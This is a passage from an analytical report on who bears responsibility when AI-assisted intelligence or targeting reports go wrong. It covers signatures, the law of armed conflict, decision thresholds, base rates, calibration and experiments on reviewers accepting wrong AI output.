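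Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American coverage focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

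The detector in the freighter case is protected from blame in the same way. Because it performed within tested limits, investigators who start from the technical record will look for a human error and find the analyst's.

Two accidents chosen to illustrate an idea cannot show how often this happens, and Elish does not think every system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine involved in six known overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Secrecy might give defence investigators similar time, but it might equally allow an agency to decide to blame the analyst before anyone outside hears of the case.

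Green objects to policies that require human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. He thinks the policies also do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifting blame from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case. Britain's residual-risk rating is open to his criticism because it can count an untested human check as a control. His requirement for evidence would suit defence well, but public review would not. A committee of legislators with access to secrets could do some of the reviewing instead.

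Green's conclusion also depends on how bad human oversight is. He was writing about government in general, and military reviewers may do better with training, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tentatively suggests of West Point cadets. If an agency could show that its analysts caught most wrong labels, Green's objection would be much weaker there.

### What commanders have always taken on trust

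Long before AI, commanders answered for work they could not check, such as an informant's account or a count of tanks. If responsibility required full knowledge, no general would ever have been responsible for a battle. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, point out that commanders have trusted fallible humans for millennia.

Comparing the software to a staff officer works up to a point. A general can question a staff officer, knows the officer's record, and can end the officer's career, which gives the officer a reason to be careful. Software has no such incentive. Its errors also repeat, so a model that confuses similar ship names may do so in every report it drafts, whereas a tired officer misreads one invoice.

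When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army helped to restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute, according to a retired colonel whom Balis and O'Neill interviewed. This gave the supervisor a personal stake in the machine's work. Intelligence has no equivalent, because the person who vouches for a report is seldom the one in danger if it is wrong, and a bad report may go unnoticed for years.

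Another defence of human sign-off is that people can share responsibility without losing it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* holds that AI takes over only the functional part of a human role, so responsibility may move to other people but never disappears. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates "responsibility gaps", meaning harms for which nobody is responsible.

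In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, which is about decisions to go to war, Mitja Sienknecht argues that there is a responsibility gap because AI is too opaque, and involves too many people, for anyone to attribute a machine's decision to one individual. Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which someone takes responsibility for the decisions of an agent that cannot bear it, and would add an AI oversight body to the decision process to make this possible.

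These positions are closer than they look, since responsibility that no single person bears may still be shared among several people. But each share can be very small. In the freighter case, four people made minor and partly excusable mistakes (counting whoever wrote "validated"), and blaming each in proportion would mean four mild reprimands for a sailor's death. This count omits whoever designed a process in which nobody had to match shipping papers to ships. That person had the authority to change the process and was not working to a deadline that evening.

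The most practical argument for a named approver is that an executive whose name will appear in an inquiry has a reason to demand evidence beforehand. But the same executive also has a reason to demand reassurance, which is easier to get, such as a statement on file that technical staff have validated the system. Balis and O'Neill warn that people who receive expert opinion are more likely to accept it than to doubt it, and that some commanders ask for new intelligence when what they first receive contradicts their preconceptions. A signature probably does more good if the signer must also write down something specific, such as the error rate.

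### Blame, liability and accountability

Arguments about who is "responsible" often confuse moral blame, legal liability and organisational accountability. Moral blame concerns what people deserve, given what they could know and do. Legal liability concerns whether a court can impose a penalty or order compensation. Organisational accountability is the duty to explain a decision to a superior or a legislature and to accept the consequences, such as losing one's post. For example, a minister may resign over an official's mistake without having done anything wrong.

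The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade raised questions of criminal responsibility, discipline and compensation, which were answered differently. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had a committee examine NATO's air campaign. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee found that the aircrew bore no responsibility for having the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA nevertheless dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States agreed to pay $28 million to China for the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

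A signature contributes most to organisational accountability, because an organisation can decide in advance who must answer for a decision, though not who will deserve blame for it. A signature may be evidence in court of what the signer knew, but it does not create criminal guilt.

### What the law expects of a commander

The law of armed conflict applies in war, so suppose the two countries in the freighter case are at war. The crates have been unloaded and moved to a warehouse, and a commander must decide whether to bomb it.

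Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but Wolf (2025) says in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the rule is probably also customary law. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a check would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay or missed targets. On this reading, a commander may sometimes skip a slow check, but not merely because software has already given an answer.

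The law allows a commander to rely on staff work rather than verify everything personally, provided that the commander has arranged for the staff to do it properly. The ICTY committee wrote that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders have to base decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time.

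Much of target verification happens before there is a result to sign. Wolf divides it into stages: deciding which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, choosing a method for recognising them, choosing the features to look for, and only then classifying and finding a particular object. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, and that some of the necessary precautions are outside the operator's control. For example, if long crates are a poor sign of missiles, an analyst who confirms that the crates are long has not made the attack any safer. The commander may have to choose a slower method that relies on people, if it produces fewer false identifications and the military disadvantage is tolerable.

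Even when the target is correctly identified, the commander must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A data scientist's approval of the detector has no bearing on that judgement. Lawyers assess it against what a reasonable commander would have done, a standard that *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines for AI-assisted targeting.

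Criminal liability is narrower. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) explains that a conviction for a war crime usually requires purpose or knowledge. The main exception is command responsibility, under which a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander "should have known" about. Commanders must also seek out reasonably available information and may not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances. One such assurance is that technical staff have validated the system. Relying on it might be reasonable the first time, but would be hard to justify after the detector's mistakes had sent bombers to three warehouses full of pipe.

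Scharf and Bazzy want courts to go further and treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander who should have known that a system was producing unlawful targets could then be guilty, and so could developers, procurement officers and operators who had authority over some part of it. They would also extend accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no fault.

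This is a proposal, and it fits poorly with existing doctrine. Command responsibility applies to superiors who have effective control over people who commit crimes, and software cannot commit a crime. Treating a programmer as the commander is also awkward, because the programmer may have no power to switch the system off once an army has it. Scharf and Bazzy concede that the "should have known" standard is hard to apply to an opaque system. Under current law, a commander who took reasonable care and relied on a plausible but false report has probably committed no crime, even if many people died.

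### Who should sign for what

Organisations have more freedom than courts because they can choose what each signature covers. The executive could sign alone, the executive could sign with the data scientist holding a veto, or each person could sign for a separate question. Under the third option, the data scientist states whether the system suits this kind of material and how often it is wrong, the analyst states whether the evidence supports the judgement, and the executive states whether the action is worth the risk that the report is mistaken. The table shows who would answer for each fault in the freighter case, and for the opposite fault of ignoring a correct report.

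| What goes wrong | Executive alone signs | Data scientist can also veto | Each signs for a separate question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report omits the detector's error rate | Executive, who never saw the rate | Data scientist | Data scientist |
| The invoice belongs to another ship | Executive, who never saw the invoice | Executive; the data scientist cannot see it either | Analyst |
| The draft ignores the port record | Executive, who does not know it exists | Executive, for the same reason | Analyst, if the question covers uncited documents |
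| The summary says "validated" | Executive | Data scientist, if the final text comes back for approval | Nobody, unless someone signs for the summary |
| The navy boards without waiting for a second image | Executive | Executive | Executive |
| A sound report goes unused | Executive | Possibly the data scientist, who may never find out | Whoever refused to sign |

Having only the executive sign is simple and suits organisational accountability, since everyone knows who must explain the decision. But the executive fails the knowledge condition for responsibility for nearly everything that went wrong before the report arrived.

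A veto would have let the data scientist insist on the error rate. But it would also give power over the whole operation to someone who does not know what is at stake and will find it safer to block a doubtful report than to let it through. The data scientist may not always be able to use a formal veto, either. Müller and colleagues warn that senior users can overrule the integrators who fit AI into an organisation, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and that such imbalances of power lead employees to keep quiet. A junior data scientist facing an admiral is in much the same position.

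Separate signatures match the conditions for responsibility best, because people sign only for what they can know. They are weakest where one person's work passes to the next, because each signer can truthfully say that their own part was sound, as the data scientist could in the freighter case. An organisation could reduce this problem by sending the executive's three sentences back to the analyst and the data scientist, who would sign that the summary fairly represents their findings. This would take a few minutes, and the data scientist would presumably remove the word "validated".

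## How accepting or rejecting a result works out in numbers

If a data scientist, an analyst and an executive each sign off on the answer to a separate question, someone still has to combine their answers into one decision. This section uses elementary probability to show how to combine them and how much harm a missing figure can do. All the worked examples are illustrative, and their numbers are made up unless attributed to a named source.

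### When a result is good enough to act on

Let p be the probability that a result is right. Let B be the gain from acting on a true result, including any harm the action prevents, and C the loss from acting on a false one. Both are measured against doing nothing, in any units the executive likes. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. That is the same as acting when

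p > C/(B + C).

*Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical statistics, derives this rule for doctors treating patients who may not have the disease. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more. This threshold means he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

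In the freighter case, suppose that stopping a ship with missile parts is worth 3 units and stopping a harmless one does 1 unit of harm (C). The threshold is then 1/(3 + 1), or 25 per cent. If boarding a harmless ship could end a ceasefire, C might be 12, and the threshold would be 12/(3 + 12), or 80 per cent. With the same report and a p of 60 per cent, the executive should board in the first case but not in the second.

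The analyst's "probably", which means 55 to 80 per cent under the American standard, is precise enough for both decisions. If C were 7, the threshold would be 70 per cent, which is within that range, so the executive would need a narrower estimate. British analysts also use a standard set of phrases, the Probability Yardstick, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

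The executive has to supply B and C, because they know about the ceasefire and have the authority to decide what it is worth. Test results don't contain these values. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the weighting as subjective and expects it to vary between doctors and between patients. The data scientist supplies the probability that the detector's label is right, and the analyst extends it from the crates to the cargo. Wanting to board the ship does not justify raising p.

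The data scientist who sets a detector's cut-off may be choosing B and C without realising it. A detector gives each object a score and reports those above the cut-off. McClelland's (2011) chapter for American intelligence agencies, *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, explains that a higher cut-off brings fewer false alarms and more misses but makes the detector no better at telling missiles from pipe. Any cut-off therefore implies a view about which mistake is worse, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* also points out. If the scores are true probabilities, leaving the cut-off at 0.5 gives B and C the same value.

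A recent disaster can also affect where people set the threshold. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark judged that an Iraqi jet was not hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The following year the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. McClelland thinks the first mistake probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk the second. He infers this from the sequence of events, though experiments do show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of errors change.

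The rule also gives a value for waiting. With p at 60 per cent, B at 3 and C at 12, boarding immediately loses 3 units on average, so the navy should do nothing if it has to decide now. A second image that settled the question would let it board only if the cargo were missile parts, for an average gain of 1.8 units. It should wait for the image if the delay would lose it less than 1.8. With C at 1, boarding immediately gains 1.4 on average, so the same image adds only 0.4.

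### Rare targets and false alarms

The probability that an alert is right depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the thing sought occurs among all the cases examined. Call the base rate b, the share of real cases that the detector finds h, and the share of other cases that it wrongly flags f. The share of alerts that are right is then

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

A hypothetical detector finds 95 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. It examines 100,000 objects a day, and one in 1,000 is a launcher. It finds 95 of the 100 launchers, but also flags 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 8.7 per cent, are correct. That share would be higher if launchers were more common.

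| Base rate (illustrative) | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

McClelland gives a similar example, in which 2 per cent of a company's employees take drugs and a test catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Only 28 per cent of those who test positive are drug users. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the "base-rate trap". A surveillance system can reduce false alarms by requiring a person to match more suspicious attributes, but beyond a certain point it also starts to miss real targets.

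Test results can mislead in the same way. In the freighter case, about three in ten "canister" labels were wrong in tests. Suppose that half the crates in those tests were canisters. The detector then applied that label to real canisters 7/3 times as often as to harmless crates. If only one crate in five on suspicious ships is a canister, the share of correct labels falls from 70 per cent to 37 per cent. If one in fifty is, it falls to 4.5 per cent. The executive who obtained the three-in-ten figure would still have needed to know what proportion of the test crates were canisters.

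Commanders seem to make a rough version of this adjustment. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses why American planners might tolerate more detection errors in a Pacific sea battle than in a city. An object in a declared war zone at sea is more likely to be hostile, which raises p, and fewer civilians are nearby, which lowers C. The argument fails if fishing boats are still in the area.

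### Whether stated confidence is a probability

Many systems attach a confidence score to each result. The score can be used as p only if it is calibrated, and the only way to check calibration is to compare past scores with what turned out to be true. The table makes this comparison for two illustrative detectors, with 100 results at each score.

| Stated confidence | Right, detector A | Right, detector B |
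|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 62 |
| 70% | 71 | 55 |
| 50% | 49 | 48 |

An executive with a threshold of 80 per cent would act on the 90 per cent results from either detector. With B at 3 and C at 12, a hundred such actions would gain 150 units with detector A and lose 270 with detector B. Anyone who has the table can correct detector B's scores by reading its 90 per cent as 62, which is below the threshold. Poor calibration therefore does the most harm when nobody has measured it. Good calibration alone is not enough, since a detector that gave every crate the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling crates apart.

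The table also goes out of date when conditions change. An experimental US Air Force targeting system reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about 25 per cent of the time, according to the general quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air Force Times dates the case to 2021 and says the low score came in real conditions. The gap was large enough to reverse almost any decision to accept or reject a result, though one old experimental system is weak evidence about current detectors.

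A further problem with language models is that their stated confidence is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. The paper advocates a rival kind of model, but some tests support it on this point. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got only 16 to 29 per cent of a hard test right stated confidence levels 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

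Stronger models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without inside knowledge. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and stated 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

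*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that calibration improved four to seven times when a model's stated confidence was steered to match its internal estimate of its own accuracy. That requires access to the model's inner workings, which buyers of commercial models often lack. An agency without it could build its own calibration table by scoring a few hundred old drafts against what is now known to be true. This would work for puzzles such as the location of tanks, but hardly for mysteries, which have no definite answer to score against.

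### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Reviewers catch some errors but also reject some correct results. Experiments can measure how often real reviewers do each, but this example simply assumes a reviewer who rejects half of all wrong results and 10 per cent of correct ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 results from a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and to 10,000 from one that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time.

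| | 5% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 250 | 25 |
| Correct results rejected | 950 | 995 |
| Wrong results accepted | 250 | 25 |
| Correct results accepted | 8,550 | 8,955 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 79% | 97.5% |

With the first system, review cuts the share of wrong results from 5 to 2.8 per cent. That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the phrase "a human has checked it" suggests. With the better system, nearly all the results the reviewer rejects are right.

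Whether the review helps again depends on B and C. If rejected results go no further, the reviewer of the first system prevents 250 wrong actions and blocks 950 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. For the better system, it must do almost 40 times as much. An agency could therefore improve its software, keep the same conscientious reviewer, and end up worse off. It can avoid much of this loss by treating a rejection as a request for a second look, which requires 1,020 second looks for every 10,000 results.

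The opposite case is a poor detector. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. If exactly half were wrong, 36 per cent of the detections that the reviewer in the example accepted would still be wrong.

The same reviewer's two rejection rates can change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as the detection of warning signs, and notes that how people interpret a sign depends partly on how bad they think the consequences of an error or an intervention would be. A reviewer whose superiors complain about delays will probably reject fewer results, both right and wrong. Kraus describes an officer rapidly agreeing with an algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Whether that was a mistake depends on how often the algorithm was wrong.

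An agency can measure both rates by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work. McClelland argues that keeping score also improves performance. He cites Dutch weather forecasters who learned after a year that they were overforecasting and were markedly more accurate a year later. Intelligence reviewers may wait years for the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get the next day.

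### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose now that two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors. Let m be that share, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of incorrect results, and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 4 per cent. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12 per cent. If they rely entirely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes with it, they both miss 20 per cent, so the second reviewer catches no additional errors. A second reviewer who can reject results also adds mistaken rejections. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of correct results, together they reject 19 per cent.

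Agencies short of staff may want to use another language model as the second reviewer. Estimates of how far models share errors vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 among 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Forecasts may show a higher correlation because the same surprising event makes every forecaster wrong. Using these figures for ρ is a rough approximation, but both reviewers would miss about 16 per cent of errors at 0.77 and about 8 per cent at 0.25.

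Better models may not help here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as capability rose. Taking a vote does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

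A person and a model may do better together because they tend to fail for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes this argument about doctors, but warns that the advantage is plausible rather than guaranteed, and that it weakens when the doctor defers to the model or the model conforms to the doctor. An analyst who starts from the model's draft has already lost some independence.

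The same reasoning applies to evidence. Suppose one in five suspicious ships on the freighter's route carries missile parts, so the odds that such a ship carries them are 1 to 4. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how many times as often it appears with ships that carry missile parts as with ships that don't. For simplicity, the table treats canisters and missile parts as the same thing.

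| Evidence (illustrative) | Multiplies the odds by | Probability of missile parts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 20% |
| Detector's label | 7/3 | 37% |
| Nine hours without a position signal | 2 | 54% |
| Invoice for guidance components | 10 | 92% |

The executive should board at 92 per cent, even with a ceasefire at stake. But the invoice belongs to another ship, so the true figure is 54 per cent. If a port record listing irrigation pipe is found three times as often with innocent ships as with guilty ones, it lowers the figure to 28 per cent. The wrong letter in a ship's name distorted the result far more than any plausible flaw in the detector would. Multiplying is also wrong if two pieces of evidence share an origin, so two reports derived from the same invoice should be counted once.

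### Minutes per result

Reviewing a thousand results a day at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours without a break. To cover every day of the year with people who each work 220 days, the agency needs to employ about 35. Having a second reviewer check every result doubles that number. The illustrative launcher detector would keep 23 reviewers busy each day, with nearly two hours of review time for every real launcher in the alerts.

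False alarms have been a problem in computer security for years. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out that an analyst must examine every one. It compares a real workload of about 14 alerts an hour with the 442,000 false alerts that some published techniques would generate.

Military targeting figures suggest similar pressure. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In earlier exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched one that had needed more than 2,000. Breaking Defense reported that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. At that rate, if all 20 people did nothing but review, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

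Yet the totals do not rule out careful review. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Seven full-time reviewers could spend about ten minutes on each target. The first day would have required more reviewers, and the total excludes candidate targets that officers examined and rejected.

Review can also use up the time that AI saves. In a US Air Force exercise reported by Breaking Defense, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to write three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. If checking each plan took ten minutes, checking all ten would take 100 minutes.

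NGA produces millions of detections a day, and each million would need about 21,000 reviewers under such a scheme, so an agency has to choose what people look at. A check is most useful when the stakes are high and p is close enough to the threshold for the check to change the decision. But this sorting relies on calibrated scores, because some of an overconfident detector's worst mistakes will miss review. Checking a random sample of the results that skipped review would help catch them.

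### What the reviewer has to know

These calculations need six kinds of information, and no one in the usual chain has all of them.

| Information | What it determines | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates under conditions like the present ones | How much an alert should change anyone's mind | Data scientist |
| Base rate | How likely the result was before the alert | Analyst, from past cases |
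| Calibration | Whether a score can stand in for p | Data scientist |
| Provenance | Which evidence concerns this case, and what shares an origin | Analyst, if the system keeps a record |
| Independent corroboration | How far p can safely rise | Analyst or second reviewer |
| Cost of each kind of mistake | The threshold for acting | Executive |

The reviewer does not need to understand how a neural network works to do any of this, but should take some care over the phrase "conditions like the present ones". The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, put Maven's success rate at identifying tanks at about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. An analyst looking at a snowy field needs the 30 per cent figure, because an average over all weather would be misleading.

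The base rate is probably the easiest item to overlook. The data scientist knows how common canisters were in the test set but not how common they are on this shipping route. The analyst may have a good idea of how common they are on the route but no reason to think that the detector's error rate depends on that. Unless someone asks them both, the executive can end up with a wrong probability even if each has done their own job properly.

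### Where the arithmetic stops working

The model treats every result as either right or wrong, but a report can be partly right. It can identify the right cargo but the wrong ship, or be right about a convoy but wrong about why it is moving. B and C also reduce many considerations to two numbers. An average gain over many decisions matters little if one bad decision starts a war, and a large military gain cannot make it lawful to attack a target that nobody has properly verified.

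Deception is a more serious problem because it changes the error rates. A smuggler who learns that the detector looks for long crates can pack missile parts in short ones, and the detector may then find almost none of the real shipments. The smuggler can also load long crates of pipe onto a dozen other ships to embarrass the navy when it searches them. Test results from before the smuggler adapted then overstate the detector's accuracy by an unknown amount. Using a second model to check the first may not help, because the same trick may fool both.

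Events without precedent have no base rate. Two competent analysts may put the chance that a government will use a weapon for the first time at 5 per cent and 40 per cent, with no past cases to show who is closer. The executive can still work out the threshold for acting. If it is 2 per cent, because ignoring a true warning would be catastrophic and needless precautions would do little harm, both estimates support taking precautions. If it is 20 per cent, the decision depends on which analyst the executive believes.

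## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong output

Real reviewers may reject far more or far fewer than half of all wrong results, a share chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. To measure how many errors get through, researchers give people advice or AI output that contains deliberate errors and count how many the participants accept. The researchers know every correct answer, which an agency rarely does with real reports, but the tasks are usually short and few participants are analysts.

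### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

The experiment closest to military work was first run on the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but in both cases the advice was right only about half the time.

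People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

Half the advice was correct, though, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there were also few real experts at the top of the scale. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. Among them, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they changed an answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

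Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent.

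The paper also contains a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, which gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they are calculated from different totals. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. But the advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, roughly 258, and 20 out of 258 is about 8 per cent. The regression used only trials with wrong advice, so its figures are the better guide to how often people accept an error.

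The same problem affects the paper's most surprising result. The paper classifies about 45 per cent of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice, and concludes that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. For the cadets, that means 229 rejections in about 258 trials where the AI was right, or nearly nine in ten, which is hard to believe. Many cadets had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The paper says it counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but its totals match the number of all easy trials with AI advice. The 45 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

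The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice looks real, but its cause is unclear. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, although five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it. If knowledge of AI were the reason, one would expect it to predict fewer errors within the sample, but it did not. West Point also selects its students, so they may have been more careful before they arrived.

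Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent otherwise). The description had almost no effect on the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin count this in the cadets' favour. Relying on the description was sensible because the cadets had no other information about the adviser's quality, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The executive in the freighter case was in a similar position after reading that technical staff had "validated" the system.

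These results do not show how executives handle reports. The cadets were students of about 22 who had never had to defend a decision to a minister. They had ten seconds to judge a picture, with a guide that settled the question. The executive had until evening and could ask questions, but had only three sentences to work from and no picture. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, such as failing to notice a ship that the system never flagged.

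The samples are also hard to compare because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but willingness to believe an AI might depend on it. The public sample also came from nine countries, so nationality could account for some of the difference between the groups' results.

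### Which errors people notice

Most intelligence review is more like checking a document than identifying an aircraft. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures. Each worker saw ten suggested figures, each beside the table it came from. The researchers scored the workers' checks of the last seven, four of which were wrong.

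Workers caught 82 per cent of typing errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke the rules for valid entries, even though the rules were on the screen. They also rejected good output that they did not understand. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from purchased energy, and only 21 per cent of workers judged it correctly.

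The freighter report contained both kinds of error. Most people would probably notice a one-letter difference between two ships' names if they saw them side by side. Inferring missile parts from long crates is more like breaking a rule, because a reviewer has to know what else comes in long crates to catch the mistake. Trying harder may not help much with this second kind of error. Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, and about as long on figures they misjudged as on those they judged correctly.

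Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer mistaken rejections. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. An agency that makes analysts justify each rejection might find that they, too, reject less. Whether that is good depends on which mistake does more harm. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the supposed AI made people better or worse at the task.

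People also miss many wrong answers when the reasoning is harder. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Even with the most effective aid tested, they corrected only 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers.

### Cognitive surrender

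A reviewer may also stop working on the problem and adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning.

Shaw and Nave's three experiments had 1,372 participants and used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting one on others.

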